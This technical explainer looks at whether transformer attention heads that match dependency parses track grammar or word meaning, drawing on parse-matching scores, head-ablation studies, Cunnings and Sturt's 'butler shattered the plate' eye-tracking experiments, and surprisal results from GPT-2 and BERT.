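# Separating grammatical links from semantic relatedness when probing attention heads

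## Attention heads, grammatical links and word meaning

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It brings information from other words in a text to the word that the model is processing. When a head links "shattered" to "plate" in the phrase "the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered", it could be following the grammar of the phrase or the meanings of its words. "Plate" is the object of "shattered", so a head that tracks verbs and their objects ought to connect the two. But a head that ignored grammar and only matched breakable nouns to verbs of breaking would make the same connection. The word "cup" helps to distinguish the two kinds of head, because a cup breaks as easily as a plate but "cup" is not the object of "shattered".

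Researchers often describe heads by the grammatical relation they seem to track. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of a BERT head that connects the word "its" sharply to "plant", the noun it modifies, across five intervening tokens. But in ordinary text, grammatically linked words are usually related in meaning too. People write about butlers shattering plates, for example, but hardly ever about butlers shattering letters. Sometimes meaning even determines how readers parse a sentence. McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, give the example "We met the owner of the company that was sold yesterday". Grammar alone allows either the owner or the company to be the thing sold, and readers choose the company because owners are rarely sold. A head could therefore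 match the grammar of most sentences while relying partly or entirely on what the words mean.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, in which each attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token when it attends to others, the key represents it as a candidate to attend to, and the value is the information it passes on.

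Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, write the calculation out for one pair of words. For word $i$ looking at word $j$, the head first computes a score from the query of $i$ and the key of $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product on top multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original transformer. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training slows down. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

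$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $m$ runs over all the words that word $i$ may look at, including itself. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one word add up to 1. Last, the head mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

One more learned matrix reshapes this mix, and the model adds the result to its vector for word $i$.

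Suppose "shattered" could attend to only three words, with scores of 2 for "plate", 1 for "cup" and 0 for "butler". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a noun that also scores 2 replaces "cup", the weight on "plate" drops to 0.47, even though its score is still 2. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a noun can lose weight only because the score in another position has increased.

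Nothing in these formulas is specific to grammar or meaning. The query and key depend on whatever the word vectors contain, so the learned matrices could pick out a grammatical property, such as being a verb's object, a semantic one, such as being brittle, or a blend of the two. The weight is a single number in each case, so it doesn't show which of these produced it.

Attention heads are arranged in layers. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own matrices, and the layer passes its updated vectors to the next. BERT-base and the small version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each have 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144. The notation (layer, head) identifies a head. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, counts from zero, so (3, 7) is the eighth head in the fourth layer. McGee and Blank use a hyphen and would write 3-7.

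A head's layer affects what its weights refer to. In the lowest layer, the vector at "cup" carries little more than the word and its position. A few layers up, heads in lower layers have added information from "butler" and "with", so a weight on "cup" applies to that information as well as to the word.

### Looking backwards and looking both ways

GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that this task would be trivial if the model had access to that word. A mask prevents this by setting the score of every later word to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each word can therefore attend only to itself and the words before it.

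BERT has no such mask. It is trained to fill in words hidden from a passage using the text on both sides, so every word can attend to every other. The head that connects "its" forward to "plant" could not exist in GPT-2, where "plant" would have to attend back to "its".

In GPT-2, "shattered" can attend to "plate", but "plate" can't attend to "shattered", so the vector at "plate" is the same whichever verb follows. In BERT, the vector at "plate" may contain information about "shattered" from the first layer onwards, which makes a BERT head's weights harder to attribute to the two words taken separately.

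One-way attention also constrains the test sentences. In GPT-2, a verb can attend to its object only if the object comes first, but in ordinary English word order ("the butler shattered the plate") the object follows the verb. A relative clause moves the object to the front, as in "the plate that the butler shattered". Linguists call such a link between a verb and a displaced object a filler-gap dependency. The relative clause also leaves room between the object and the verb for a second noun, such as "cup".

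### Grammatical links

A syntactic dependency is a directed grammatical link between two words. In "United canceled the flight", an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their chapter on dependency parsing, "flight" depends on "canceled", and the label on the link is "object". A label like this names the noun's grammatical role, the position it holds in the structure of the sentence; "United" has the role of subject. (Grammarians call the governing word of such a pair its "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

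In the butler sentence, the dependent is "plate", the noun whose grammatical link to the verb is under study. A distractor, which McGee and Blank call a "lure", is another noun with no grammatical link to that verb. "Cup" is a distractor because it attaches to "butler" through "with" and has no direct tie to "shattered". "Butler" is neither, because it is linked to the verb as its subject but that link is not the one under study.

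Calling "plate" a dependent of "shattered" departs from standard dependency annotation. A dependency tree usually allows each word only one incoming link, and in the full sentence, which begins "Sue remembered the plate", the link to "plate" comes from "remembered". The standard annotation therefore attaches the relative clause to the noun, with a link from "plate" to "shattered". Similarly, in Jurafsky and Martin's example of a flight "which was already late", the link runs from "flight" to "late". A parser that follows this convention would connect the right two words, but with the verb as the dependent and the label "relative clause". Ryu uses "syntactic dependent" in a looser, more intuitive sense, since the plate is what the butler shattered. The difference could matter to anyone who uses a parser to identify "object heads" and then expects them to work on relative clauses.

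### Plausibility and relatedness

Plausibility is how well a noun's meaning fits a given role of a verb. Ryu treats it as a match between features. For example, "shattered" takes a shatterable object, and a plate has that feature but a letter doesn't. Treating the feature as yes-or-no is a simplification, since plausibility comes in degrees (a windscreen is a better candidate than a brick, and a brick is better than a letter). As Boleda argues, word meaning tends to be more continuous and grammar more discrete, though neither is purely one or the other.

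Plausibility also depends on a word's grammatical role, not just on which words are paired. "Butler" is a plausible subject for "shattered" but an implausible object.

Semantic relatedness is looser, covering any association in meaning or use between two words, whether or not one could fill a role of the other. "Beer" is related to "ate" because people have beer with food in pubs and at dinner, and the two words appear in the same paragraphs. But beer is not a plausible object of "ate", because people drink it. Conversely, a lamp is a plausible object of "moved", but "moved" doesn't bring "lamp" to mind.

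A head could respond to either property, and the butler sentence does little to separate them. Cups can be shattered, and they presumably also appear more often than neckties in texts about things shattering. A better test would use a noun like "shards", which is strongly associated with "shattered" but is an odd object for it because shards are what is left after something shatters.

### Surprisal, and two ways to intervene

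Attention weights describe the inside of a model. The usual measure of its output in this work is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word $w$ in its context:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model gives "shattered" a probability of 1/8 after a passage about a plate, the surprisal is 3 bits. If the probability falls to 1/64 when the plate is replaced with a letter, the surprisal is 6 bits. The 3-bit difference is a plausibility effect, and the verb is one-eighth as probable with the implausible noun. Researchers compute plausibility effects in the same way for other measures, such as attention weights or the time people spend reading the verb.

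In GPT-2, attention from a verb cannot contribute to that verb's own surprisal. The model computes the probability of "shattered" at the preceding word, "accidentally", before "shattered" enters as input and can attend to "plate" and "cup". The same head may well have contributed through its output at earlier words, but the attention weight from verb to noun doesn't measure that.

A large attention weight also does not show that the model's output depends on the head. To test that, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they disable a component, typically by setting its output to zero, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes, and see whether the model still behaves the same way. In activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, they replace a component's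 activity on one input with its saved activity from another and see how far the output shifts.

### The logic of the paired control

The butler sentence comes from a reading experiment with human participants and has versions that replace "plate" with "letter" and "cup" with "tie". Ryu used these versions to make the same comparison once with the dependents and once with the distractors.

The dependents "plate" and "letter" stand in the same place and have the same grammatical link to "shattered". A head that responded only to that link would treat them alike, so a head that gives more weight to "plate" must be responding to something about the words themselves. Grammar may still play a large part, since the head might first find the verb's object by its grammatical link and then weight it by how well it fits the verb.

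The distractors test whether a head's preference for the plausible noun depends on a grammatical link. Neither "cup" nor "tie" is grammatically linked to "shattered", so a head that tracks only such links has no basis for preferring one over the other. If a head prefers the plausible noun among the distractors as well as among the dependents, the preference cannot come from a grammatical link.

Four imaginary heads show how the comparisons come out. The numbers are invented attention weights from "shattered" to each noun.

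| Imaginary head responds to | plate | letter | cup | tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammar only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| meaning, but only in the verb's object | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| meaning only | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| grammar and meaning, independently | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The distractor comparison separates the second head from the third, which the dependents alone could not do, but it does not separate the third from the fourth. Both give more weight to "plate" than to "letter" and to "cup" than to "tie". Yet the fourth gives even an implausible object twice the weight of a plausible distractor, so grammar clearly affects its weights. Detecting that difference requires comparing an object with a distractor, such as "plate" with "cup", and these differ in position as well as in grammar.

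## Choosing heads by how well they match a parse

Before comparing a head's attention to "plate" with its attention to "cup", researchers have to choose a head, and large models have more than a thousand. They usually run the model on sentences that already have dependency trees and keep the heads whose attention matches the trees most often.

### The parse-matching score

The standard version of the method comes from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*. For each word in a sentence, they found the other word that received most of a head's attention and checked whether the tree links the two. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, adapted this to models like GPT-2, where attention only runs backwards. If $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives from word $i$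 to word $j$, the most attended word is

$$\hat{\jmath}_h(i) = \arg\max_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}$$

The head's score for a relation $r$, such as verb and object, is the share of that relation's word pairs that the head connects:

$$\text{score}_r(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ in } r \text{ with } \hat{\jmath}_h(i) = j}{\text{number of pairs in } r}$$

Here $i$ is the later word of the pair and $j$ is the earlier one, regardless of which is the dependent. Researchers usually report only the best head's score for each relation. They call this score an unlabeled attachment score (UAS), after a standard measure of parser accuracy.

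Sashida and colleagues use the sentence "He sat on the chair". The parse tree links "sat" to "He" and "chair", and it links "chair" to "on" and "the". Suppose a head at "chair" gives 0.5 of its attention to "sat", 0.2 to "on", and 0.1 each to "He", "the" and "chair". The most attended word is "sat", so the head scores a hit for the link between a verb and a noun that follows a preposition. Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme, calls such a noun an oblique. The head scores nothing for the link between "chair" and "on", because each word has only one most attended word.

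Now take a head that always gives most of its attention to the previous word:

| Attending word | Most attended word | Link in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| sat | He | verb and subject |
| on | sat | none directly, but two links by way of "chair" |
| the | on | none |
| chair | the | noun and article |

On this sentence the head gets full marks for subjects and for articles without using any grammar.

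The score also ignores the size of the largest weight. A head that gives 0.60 of its attention to a plausible object and 0.40 to an implausible one gets a hit both times, provided no other word receives more, so the score misses a plausibility effect of that size. It also doesn't penalize false connections. If every noun attended to the nearest verb before it, the head would do well on objects, and the attention from nouns that aren't objects wouldn't lower its score.

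The butler sentence also requires attention in the opposite direction from most verb-object hits. When GPT-2 processes ordinary text, these hits almost always come from the noun attending back to the verb. In the butler sentence, "shattered" has to attend back to "plate", and a head that links nouns to earlier verbs won't necessarily do this.

### Fixed distances and position heads

Clark and colleagues scored the 144 heads of BERT-base on parsed articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The best head for direct objects scored 0.868 and the best for articles 0.943. Because many grammatically linked words are a typical distance apart, they compared each head with a rule that always chooses the word at the fixed distance that works best for the relation. For direct objects, the rule scored only 0.400. But for nouns that modify the noun after them, like "investment" in "investment firm", the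 rule scored 0.702 and the best head 0.704, so that head's score is not evidence that it tracks grammar.

BERT has heads that behave much like the rule. Four of them give, on average, more than half their attention to the previous word, and five give more than half to the next word. These position heads will match any relation whose two words tend to be adjacent.

Htut, Phang and colleagues found much the same in BERT-large and in RoBERTa, which has the same design but more training (*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, 2019). For objects, BERT-large's best head scored 0.864, compared with 0.405 for a fixed-distance baseline and 0.129 for a BERT with random weights. For adjectives and their nouns, the best head scored only slightly higher than the fixed-distance baseline, 0.840 compared with 0.787.

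Neither study found a head that parses whole sentences. Clark and colleagues' best head across all relations scored 0.345, while a rule that links every word to the next one scored 0.263. Htut and colleagues used each head's weights to build the complete tree with the highest total weight. Although they supplied the correct root of every sentence, the trees were not much better than those from the next-word rule. They concluded that BERT has heads that specialize in particular relations but none that works across all of them.

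A head can also specialise in a class of words. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and looked for heads that attend to function words such as "the" and "of". In the models trained on normal English, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for the majority of this attention. Such a head could match nouns with their articles and prepositions fairly well just by attending to nearby function words.

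### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights from each word must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute at a word still has to put its attention somewhere. In BERT, much of this attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues found that this token receives over half the attention in layers 6 to 10. In the head that connects objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Their gradient measurements indicated that changing the attention to the separator would hardly affect BERT's output, and they suggested that attending to it works as a "no-op" (an operation that does nothing).

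In models like GPT-2, surplus attention goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. A sink can distort the score in either direction. A head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the correct partner gets no hit. But if a sentence opens with its subject and has no start marker before it, a head that attends only to the first token will connect "sat" with "He" and get a hit for the subject.

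Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special tokens when they looked for the most attended word, and Htut and colleagues removed them. Sashida and colleagues' formula for GPT-style models has no such exclusion. They reason correctly that rescaling a head's weights does not change which one is largest, but the largest weight may be on an attention sink. They deal with sinks only when they disable heads.

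### Single links and two-link paths

Sashida and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2, with 1,200 heads), Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large on the English Web Treebank, a corpus of parsed web text. They suspected that some heads connect words that are two links apart in the parse. In "He sat on the chair", the parse links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", and a head could connect "on" directly to "sat". They chose nine types of link that each usually occur as part of one particular two-link path, and scored the heads on both the single links and the two-link paths.

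Many of the two-link pairs are adjacent words, like "sat" and "on", so a head that attends to the previous word would match them. To check for this, Sashida and colleagues rescored the three most frequent pairings with adjacent words excluded. Each cell below gives the best head's score on all word pairs, then on non-adjacent pairs only.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
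| verb and oblique noun (obl) | 0.405, 0.407 | 0.311, 0.314 | 0.266, 0.262 |
| verb and that noun's preposition (obl+case) | 0.711, 0.566 | 0.695, 0.488 | 0.626, 0.563 |
| noun and modifying noun (nmod) | 0.423, 0.426 | 0.451, 0.451 | 0.318, 0.320 |
| noun and the modifier's preposition (nmod+case) | 0.764, 0.373 | 0.829, 0.415 | 0.788, 0.440 |
| two coordinated words (conj) | 0.391, 0.391 | 0.479, 0.478 | 0.456, 0.456 |
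| first coordinated word and the conjunction (conj+cc) | 0.456, 0.374 | 0.519, 0.361 | 0.485, 0.319 |

When all pairs are counted, the two-link path beats the single link in all nine comparisons. When neighbours are excluded, it does so in only four: the verb-and-preposition path in every model, and the noun-and-preposition path in Qwen3-8B.

Leaving out adjacent words affects the noun-and-preposition path most, because in phrases like "the head of an investment firm" the preposition comes straight after the noun. The number of these pairs drops from 6,883 to 1,022. In GPT-2 XL the best score falls from 0.764 to 0.373, and the counts imply that more than nine in ten of the original best head's hits were on adjacent words. Sashida and colleagues write that the main patterns persist. That seems fair for the verb-and-preposition path, but it is hard to reconcile with their figures for the other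 two.

Excluding neighbours doesn't remove every effect of position, either. A head that always attends two words back would still get credit, and the study's score tables include no fixed-distance baseline like the ones from 2019. Sashida and colleagues note that the words in a two-link pair are usually closer together than those in the matching single link, and offer this as one explanation for the higher scores.

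BERT-large, which they scored only with neighbours included, also scores higher on the two-link paths than on the first link of each, and higher still on the second link alone, such as the one between "chair" and "on" (0.893). Because BERT attends to words in both directions, they counted a hit if either word attended most to the other.

One of the nine single links connects a noun with the verb of its relative clause, which is how standard annotation links "plate" and "shattered" in the butler sentence. The verb comes after the noun, so in GPT-style models a hit means that the verb attended back to the noun. The best heads have modest scores of 0.463 in GPT-2 XL, 0.498 in Qwen3-8B and 0.587 in Llama 3 8B. Even a high score would not identify a head that tracks objects, because the relation also includes clauses where the noun is the subject ("the butler who shattered the plate").

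### Disabling the chosen heads

To test whether the models use these heads, Sashida and colleagues flattened the heads' attention by keeping the weight on the first token and spreading the rest evenly over the other available words. If "chair" gave 0.6 of its attention to "He", that weight would stay, and "sat", "on", "the" and "chair" would get 0.1 each. Flattening the first token's weight too would have moved a lot of attention from the sink onto ordinary words, which might itself have caused any damage.

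They took the top 10% of heads for the link between verb and oblique noun, the top 10% for the verb-and-preposition path, and the two sets together. They then measured accuracy on two benchmarks. BLiMP has pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. LAMBADA asks for a missing word that depends on a long stretch of context. In GPT-2 XL the drops, in percentage points, were:

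| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| top 10% for the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| top 10% for the two-link path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Random sets of heads of the same size did less damage in each case. Most other relations and models followed the same pattern. The exceptions were loosely attached clauses (parataxis), where the chosen heads mattered about as much as random ones, and Llama 3 8B on LAMBADA, where the advantage over random heads was weak.

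The models depend on heads with high scores, but it is less clear that grammar is the reason. Ten per cent of GPT-2 XL is 120 heads, and the ranking used to choose them included adjacent words. The two-link set therefore probably contains many previous-word heads, and removing those could easily make a model worse at many tasks. Removing the two-link heads did the most damage on LAMBADA, which isn't mainly a test of grammar, although the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, since guessing gets 50% on BLiMP and almost nothing on LAMBADA. Removing random heads controls for the number of heads missing, but removing the same number of position heads would have been a more informative comparison.

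### Grammar and meaning in ordinary text

All these controls address position, not meaning, and in ordinary text a verb's grammatical partner is usually also the noun that best fits its meaning.

*Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022) measures how often meaning is enough to tell subject from object. The researchers took clauses from real text, reduced each to its verb, subject and object, and removed endings that would reveal these roles. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and had to choose the noun doing the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%.

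They also trained a small neural network to do a similar task from word vectors that represent each word's typical use. Its median accuracy was 87% over treebanks from 30 languages, and it reached 90% on the English Web Treebank, the corpus that Sashida and colleagues used.

People were most accurate on clauses with a living subject and a nonliving object ("guys cooked food") and least accurate on the reverse ("shops have owners"). Only about 5% of the English clauses were of the hardest kind. Roughly another 10% had two living participants, as in "Petrarch meets Laura", where the words alone often don't show which is the subject.

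A head that responded only to meaning could do well on a parsed corpus, because people seldom write sentences in which a distractor suits the verb better than the real object does. In "The butler holding the cup shattered the letter," such a head would link "shattered" to "cup" instead of "letter."

We can't take 89% as the score that such a head would get, though, because Mahowald and colleagues' participants chose between two nouns, one of which had to be right, whereas a head spreads its attention over every word in the sentence. Their experiment also left out clauses with pronouns, which made up 85% of the transitive clauses in their first English sample. It is hard to tell from the meaning of "he" which verbs it goes with, but its form shows that it can be a subject and not an object. In a sample of 169 clauses with pronouns, 66% contained a form that showed which word was the subject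 and which was the object. A head could also use these forms without working out the structure of the sentence.

Clark and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find each word's governing word from the attention weights of all of BERT's heads, and it was right 61% of the time. A small network given only word vectors and the distance between words, without access to BERT, was right 58% of the time. Combining the attention weights with the word vectors raised accuracy to 77%, so attention does carry information that words and distance lack. But words and distance alone were enough to reach most of the accuracy that the attention weights achieved on their own.

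Some evidence against meaning as the explanation comes from structural probes, which are small trained models that read a tree out of a language model's word vectors by estimating how many links separate each pair of words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that a word's surprisal made little difference to whether the probe recovered its links, but the distance between linked words made a large difference. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. An intervening noun could also mislead the probe.

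Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored a probe separately on each grammatical relation in five models. The usual distance between the words and the variety of governing words predicted most of the differences between relations, so position and vocabulary also look like serious alternatives to grammar as explanations. But neither study measured attention heads, and surprisal is a poor measure of plausibility because a word can be surprising for many reasons besides fitting its verb poorly.

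Testing whether heads chosen by this score follow grammar or semantic relatedness requires sentences in which the two point to different words. More parsed text of the same kind won't settle the question. Researchers have since tested such heads on implausible sentences. Another way to remove meaning is to use nonsense words.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If a readable parse helped a model with grammar, models with better probe scores should do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's on BLiMP. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's initial vector, the one it has before the model adds any context.

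Agarwal and colleagues found that none of the three probes' scores was a statistically significant predictor of BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). For the structural probe, a score ten points higher went with only about 1.3 points more on BLiMP. When they tested areas of grammar separately, two of the probes did predict how well models match words like "herself" to the right noun. But a control probe, trained to recover similarities between word vectors rather than grammar, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so they were cautious about drawing conclusions from a single correlation.

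They also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe found the link that seemed to matter and whether the model preferred the grammatical version. The sentences came from four difficult sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "plate" and "shattered". In three of the four sets, for most models, the two results agreed only 40 to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would.

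With only 32 models, the study could have missed a weak relationship. It also used trained probes and made no interventions, so it doesn't contradict Sashida and colleagues' finding that flattening heads caused damage. But it does undercut the assumption that if researchers can read a parse out of a model, the model relies on that parse when it judges a sentence. Researchers make the same assumption when they rely on an attention head's parse-matching score without disabling the head to test it.

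## The reading experiment that supplied the sentences

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, already had sentences in which a verb is grammatically linked to one noun but closer in meaning to another. Cunnings and Sturt (2018), in *Retrieval interference and semantic interpretation*, wrote the butler sentences to test whether readers recall the wrong noun when they reach the verb. At "shattered", a reader has to recall what the butler shattered. If the object is a letter but the butler has a cup, the reader may recall the cup instead and think the sentence makes more sense than it does.

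### Retrieval by cues

The experiment is based on the theory of cue-based retrieval, which holds that people can attend to only a few items at a time, so they often have to fetch an earlier word from memory to complete a grammatical link. The word they are reading supplies cues, which are features the earlier word should have. They compare these cues with every item in memory at once and usually retrieve the best match.

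Cunnings and Sturt propose that readers use two cues when they reach "shattered". The grammatical cue is that the noun should be a direct object, and the cue from the verb's meaning is that the noun should be something that can shatter. The nouns in the four versions of the sentence match these cues as follows.

| Version | Dependent matches | Distractor matches |
|---|---|---|
| plate, cup | both cues | "shatterable" only |
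| plate, tie | both cues | neither cue |
| letter, cup | "object" only | "shatterable" only |
| letter, tie | "object" only | neither cue |

Readers should slow down when the object is "letter", because the sentence is implausible. But in the letter–cup version each noun matches one cue, so readers should sometimes retrieve the cup by mistake. When they do, the sentence seems plausible and they don't slow down. On average, readers should therefore take less time on the letter–cup version than on the letter–tie version. Cunnings and Sturt call this an illusion of plausibility.

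When the object is "plate", it matches both cues, so readers are unlikely to retrieve "cup" instead. "Cup" might even compete with "plate", which would make the plate–cup version slower to read than the plate–tie version. If readers retrieved the object by grammar alone, swapping "cup" for "tie" would make no difference in any version.

A similar illusion occurs with grammar. Readers slow down at "were" in "The key to the cell unsurprisingly were rusty", because the subject, "key", is singular. They slow down less if "cell" is replaced with "cells", a plural noun that matches the verb but isn't its subject. Both versions are ungrammatical, whereas all four butler sentences are grammatical and differ only in plausibility.

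### Matching the nouns

Cunnings and Sturt wrote 40 sets of four sentences and kept 32. Before the experiment, 24 people rated how plausible each sentence was, on a scale from 1 to 7, with each noun as the verb's object. For the distractor ratings, the researchers moved the distractor into the object position, as in "Sue remembered the cup that the butler accidentally shattered in the dining room." In the 32 sets, the average rating was 6.21 for plausible dependents, 6.35 for plausible distractors, 1.80 for implausible dependents, and 1.81 for implausible distractors.

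The match matters because the design compares the effect of changing the dependent with the effect of changing the distractor. Changing "letter" to "plate" raises the rating by 4.41 points, and changing "tie" to "cup" raises it by 4.54. If the distractors had differed by only a point or two, a weak distractor effect might just reflect a weak contrast. Because the contrasts are nearly equal, a larger effect of the dependent needs another explanation. Grammar is the obvious one, although the dependent also comes earlier in the sentence and belongs to the main clause. Closeness to the verb can't explain it, because the distractor is closer.

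Another 24 people rated isolated phrases such as "the butler with the cup" and "the butler with the tie". The averages were 6.45 and 6.43, so neither kind of phrase was odder. All the dependents and distractors were inanimate, which rules out a simple preference for inanimate objects.

However, the ratings don't control for semantic relatedness. Some of the implausible objects are unrelated to their verb, like "tie" and "shattered", but others are strongly associated with it, like "laptop" and "wrote" or "knife" and "grilled".

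The rated phrases also ended before the verb, so the ratings couldn't detect phrases that make the event itself more likely. A man by a tree is more likely to be chopping something than a man by a lake, and a soldier near a gun is more likely to fire than a soldier near a house. Both contrasts appear in the materials. A reader or a language model could find "chopped" less surprising after "tree" without treating the tree as its object.

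### Reading times

Each of the two experiments had 48 native English speakers. Every participant read one version of each set, which comes to eight sentences per version, mixed in with 96 unrelated texts. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The main result concerns total viewing time, which counts every look at a word, including returns to it from later in the text. The averages, in milliseconds, were:

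| Version | Exp. 1, verb | Exp. 1, next three words | Exp. 2, verb | Exp. 2, next three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate, cup | 337 | 614 | 348 | 656 |
| plate, tie | 343 | 629 | 342 | 651 |
| letter, cup | 400 | 777 | 396 | 781 |
| letter, tie | 450 | 855 | 473 | 878 |

In Experiment 1, replacing "cup" with "tie" slowed reading at the verb by 6 ms when the object was "plate" and by 50 ms when it was "letter". The 44 ms difference is the interaction, which means the distractor's plausibility matters more when the real object is implausible. Equivalently, an implausible object slowed readers by 107 ms if the butler had a tie but only 63 ms if he had a cup.

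Cunnings and Sturt tested the logarithms of the reading times for the verb and the next three words together. The interaction was significant (p = .022). The distractor had a significant effect in implausible sentences (p = .002) but not in plausible ones (p = .663). They found no sign that the cup competed with the plate, though they warn that their study may have been too small to detect such competition. They cite an analysis of 184 people that estimated this kind of effect at 9 ms in subject–verb agreement.

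Experiment 2 instead opened the sentence with "What Sue remembered was the plate that...", which emphasises the object. The illusion did not shrink, even though earlier studies had found that people remember emphasised words more accurately. Replacing "cup" with "tie" shortened reading time at the verb by 6 ms when the object was plausible and lengthened it by 77 ms when the object was implausible, and the interaction was again significant (p = .012).

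The distractor had no detectable effect on first-pass time, the time readers spend on a region before their eyes first leave it. In Experiment 1, the average times at the verb were 250, 259, 262 and 256 ms, in the order of the table. First-pass times were longer overall for implausible objects in both experiments, so the measure was sensitive to plausibility.

Readers may first retrieve the grammatical object, with the distractor interfering only when they reread the sentence. Cunnings and Sturt are cautious about this explanation because the distractor also affected regression path time in Experiment 2. This fairly early measure runs from the first look at a region until the eyes move past it to the right.

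In Experiment 1, changing the object altered viewing time at the verb by an average of 85 ms, and changing the distractor altered it by 28 ms. Since the ratings match, this suggests that readers prioritize the grammatical object but are still influenced by a distractor that suits the verb. An attention head could similarly give most weight to the grammatical object and some to the distractor.

The illusion also occurs outside relative clauses. In *Illusions of plausibility in adjuncts and co-ordination*, Cunnings and Sturt (2023) ran two more eye-tracking experiments with 48 readers each and two self-paced reading experiments with 192 each. They found interference in both adjuncts (optional modifying phrases) and coordination, though more clearly in adjuncts.

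### A cue for every verb

"Shatterable" is a useful cue for one verb and few others. Readers would also need "readable" for "read" and "drivable" for "drove". When they read "plate", they don't know which feature a later verb will require. Cunnings and Sturt acknowledge that storing all these features with every noun may be unfeasible. Researchers who pick the features by hand also have a lot of freedom to choose ones that fit their results.

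In *A principled approach to feature selection in models of sentence processing*, Smith and Vasishth derived the features from text instead. They parsed the British National Corpus and measured how strongly each noun was associated with each grammatical slot, such as the object of "shattered". They compressed these associations into vectors of 300 numbers and used the similarity between a noun's vector and a slot's vector as a measure of plausibility.

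They then scored each of Cunnings and Sturt's sentences by how much better the distractor fitted the verb than the real object did. In implausible sentences, a one-unit increase in the standardised score was associated with reading times 54 ms shorter at the verb (95% credible interval 23 to 89 ms). In plausible sentences the estimate was 12 ms, and the interval included zero. The score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of relatedness, because the vectors come from grammatical slots and not just from words that occur near each other.

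Even a large corpus lacks some combinations of verb and noun, so *Leveraging Neural Networks for Feature Selection in Sentence Processing Models* (Hao, 2023) used GPT-2 to estimate how well a verb and noun fit together. The resulting measure correlated highly with Smith and Vasishth's and predicted Cunnings and Sturt's results.

### The same sentences in language models

Ryu gave the sentences to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT) and measured the surprisal of the verb. Ryu dropped any set in which a word of interest took more than one token. The table shows how much an implausible noun was estimated to increase surprisal, in bits.

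| Model | Dependent | Distractor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 (p < .001) | 1.57 (p = .06) | 0.89 (p = .46) |
| RoBERTa | 4.11 (p < .05) | 0.06 (p = .97) | 0.76 (p = .77) |
| BERT | 1.10 (p = .44) | 1.03 (p = .46) | 0.17 (p = .93) |
| ALBERT | 0.55 (p = .76) | 0.87 (p = .62) | 0.11 (p = .96) |

Ryu concludes that GPT-2 is the most similar to people, and suggests this is because it also processes sentences from left to right. But surprisal suits GPT-2 better than the other three models, which learned to fill in words using the text on both sides. They may be just as sensitive to plausibility but do badly on this measure. RoBERTa's estimate for dependents is nearly as large as GPT-2's, though much noisier.

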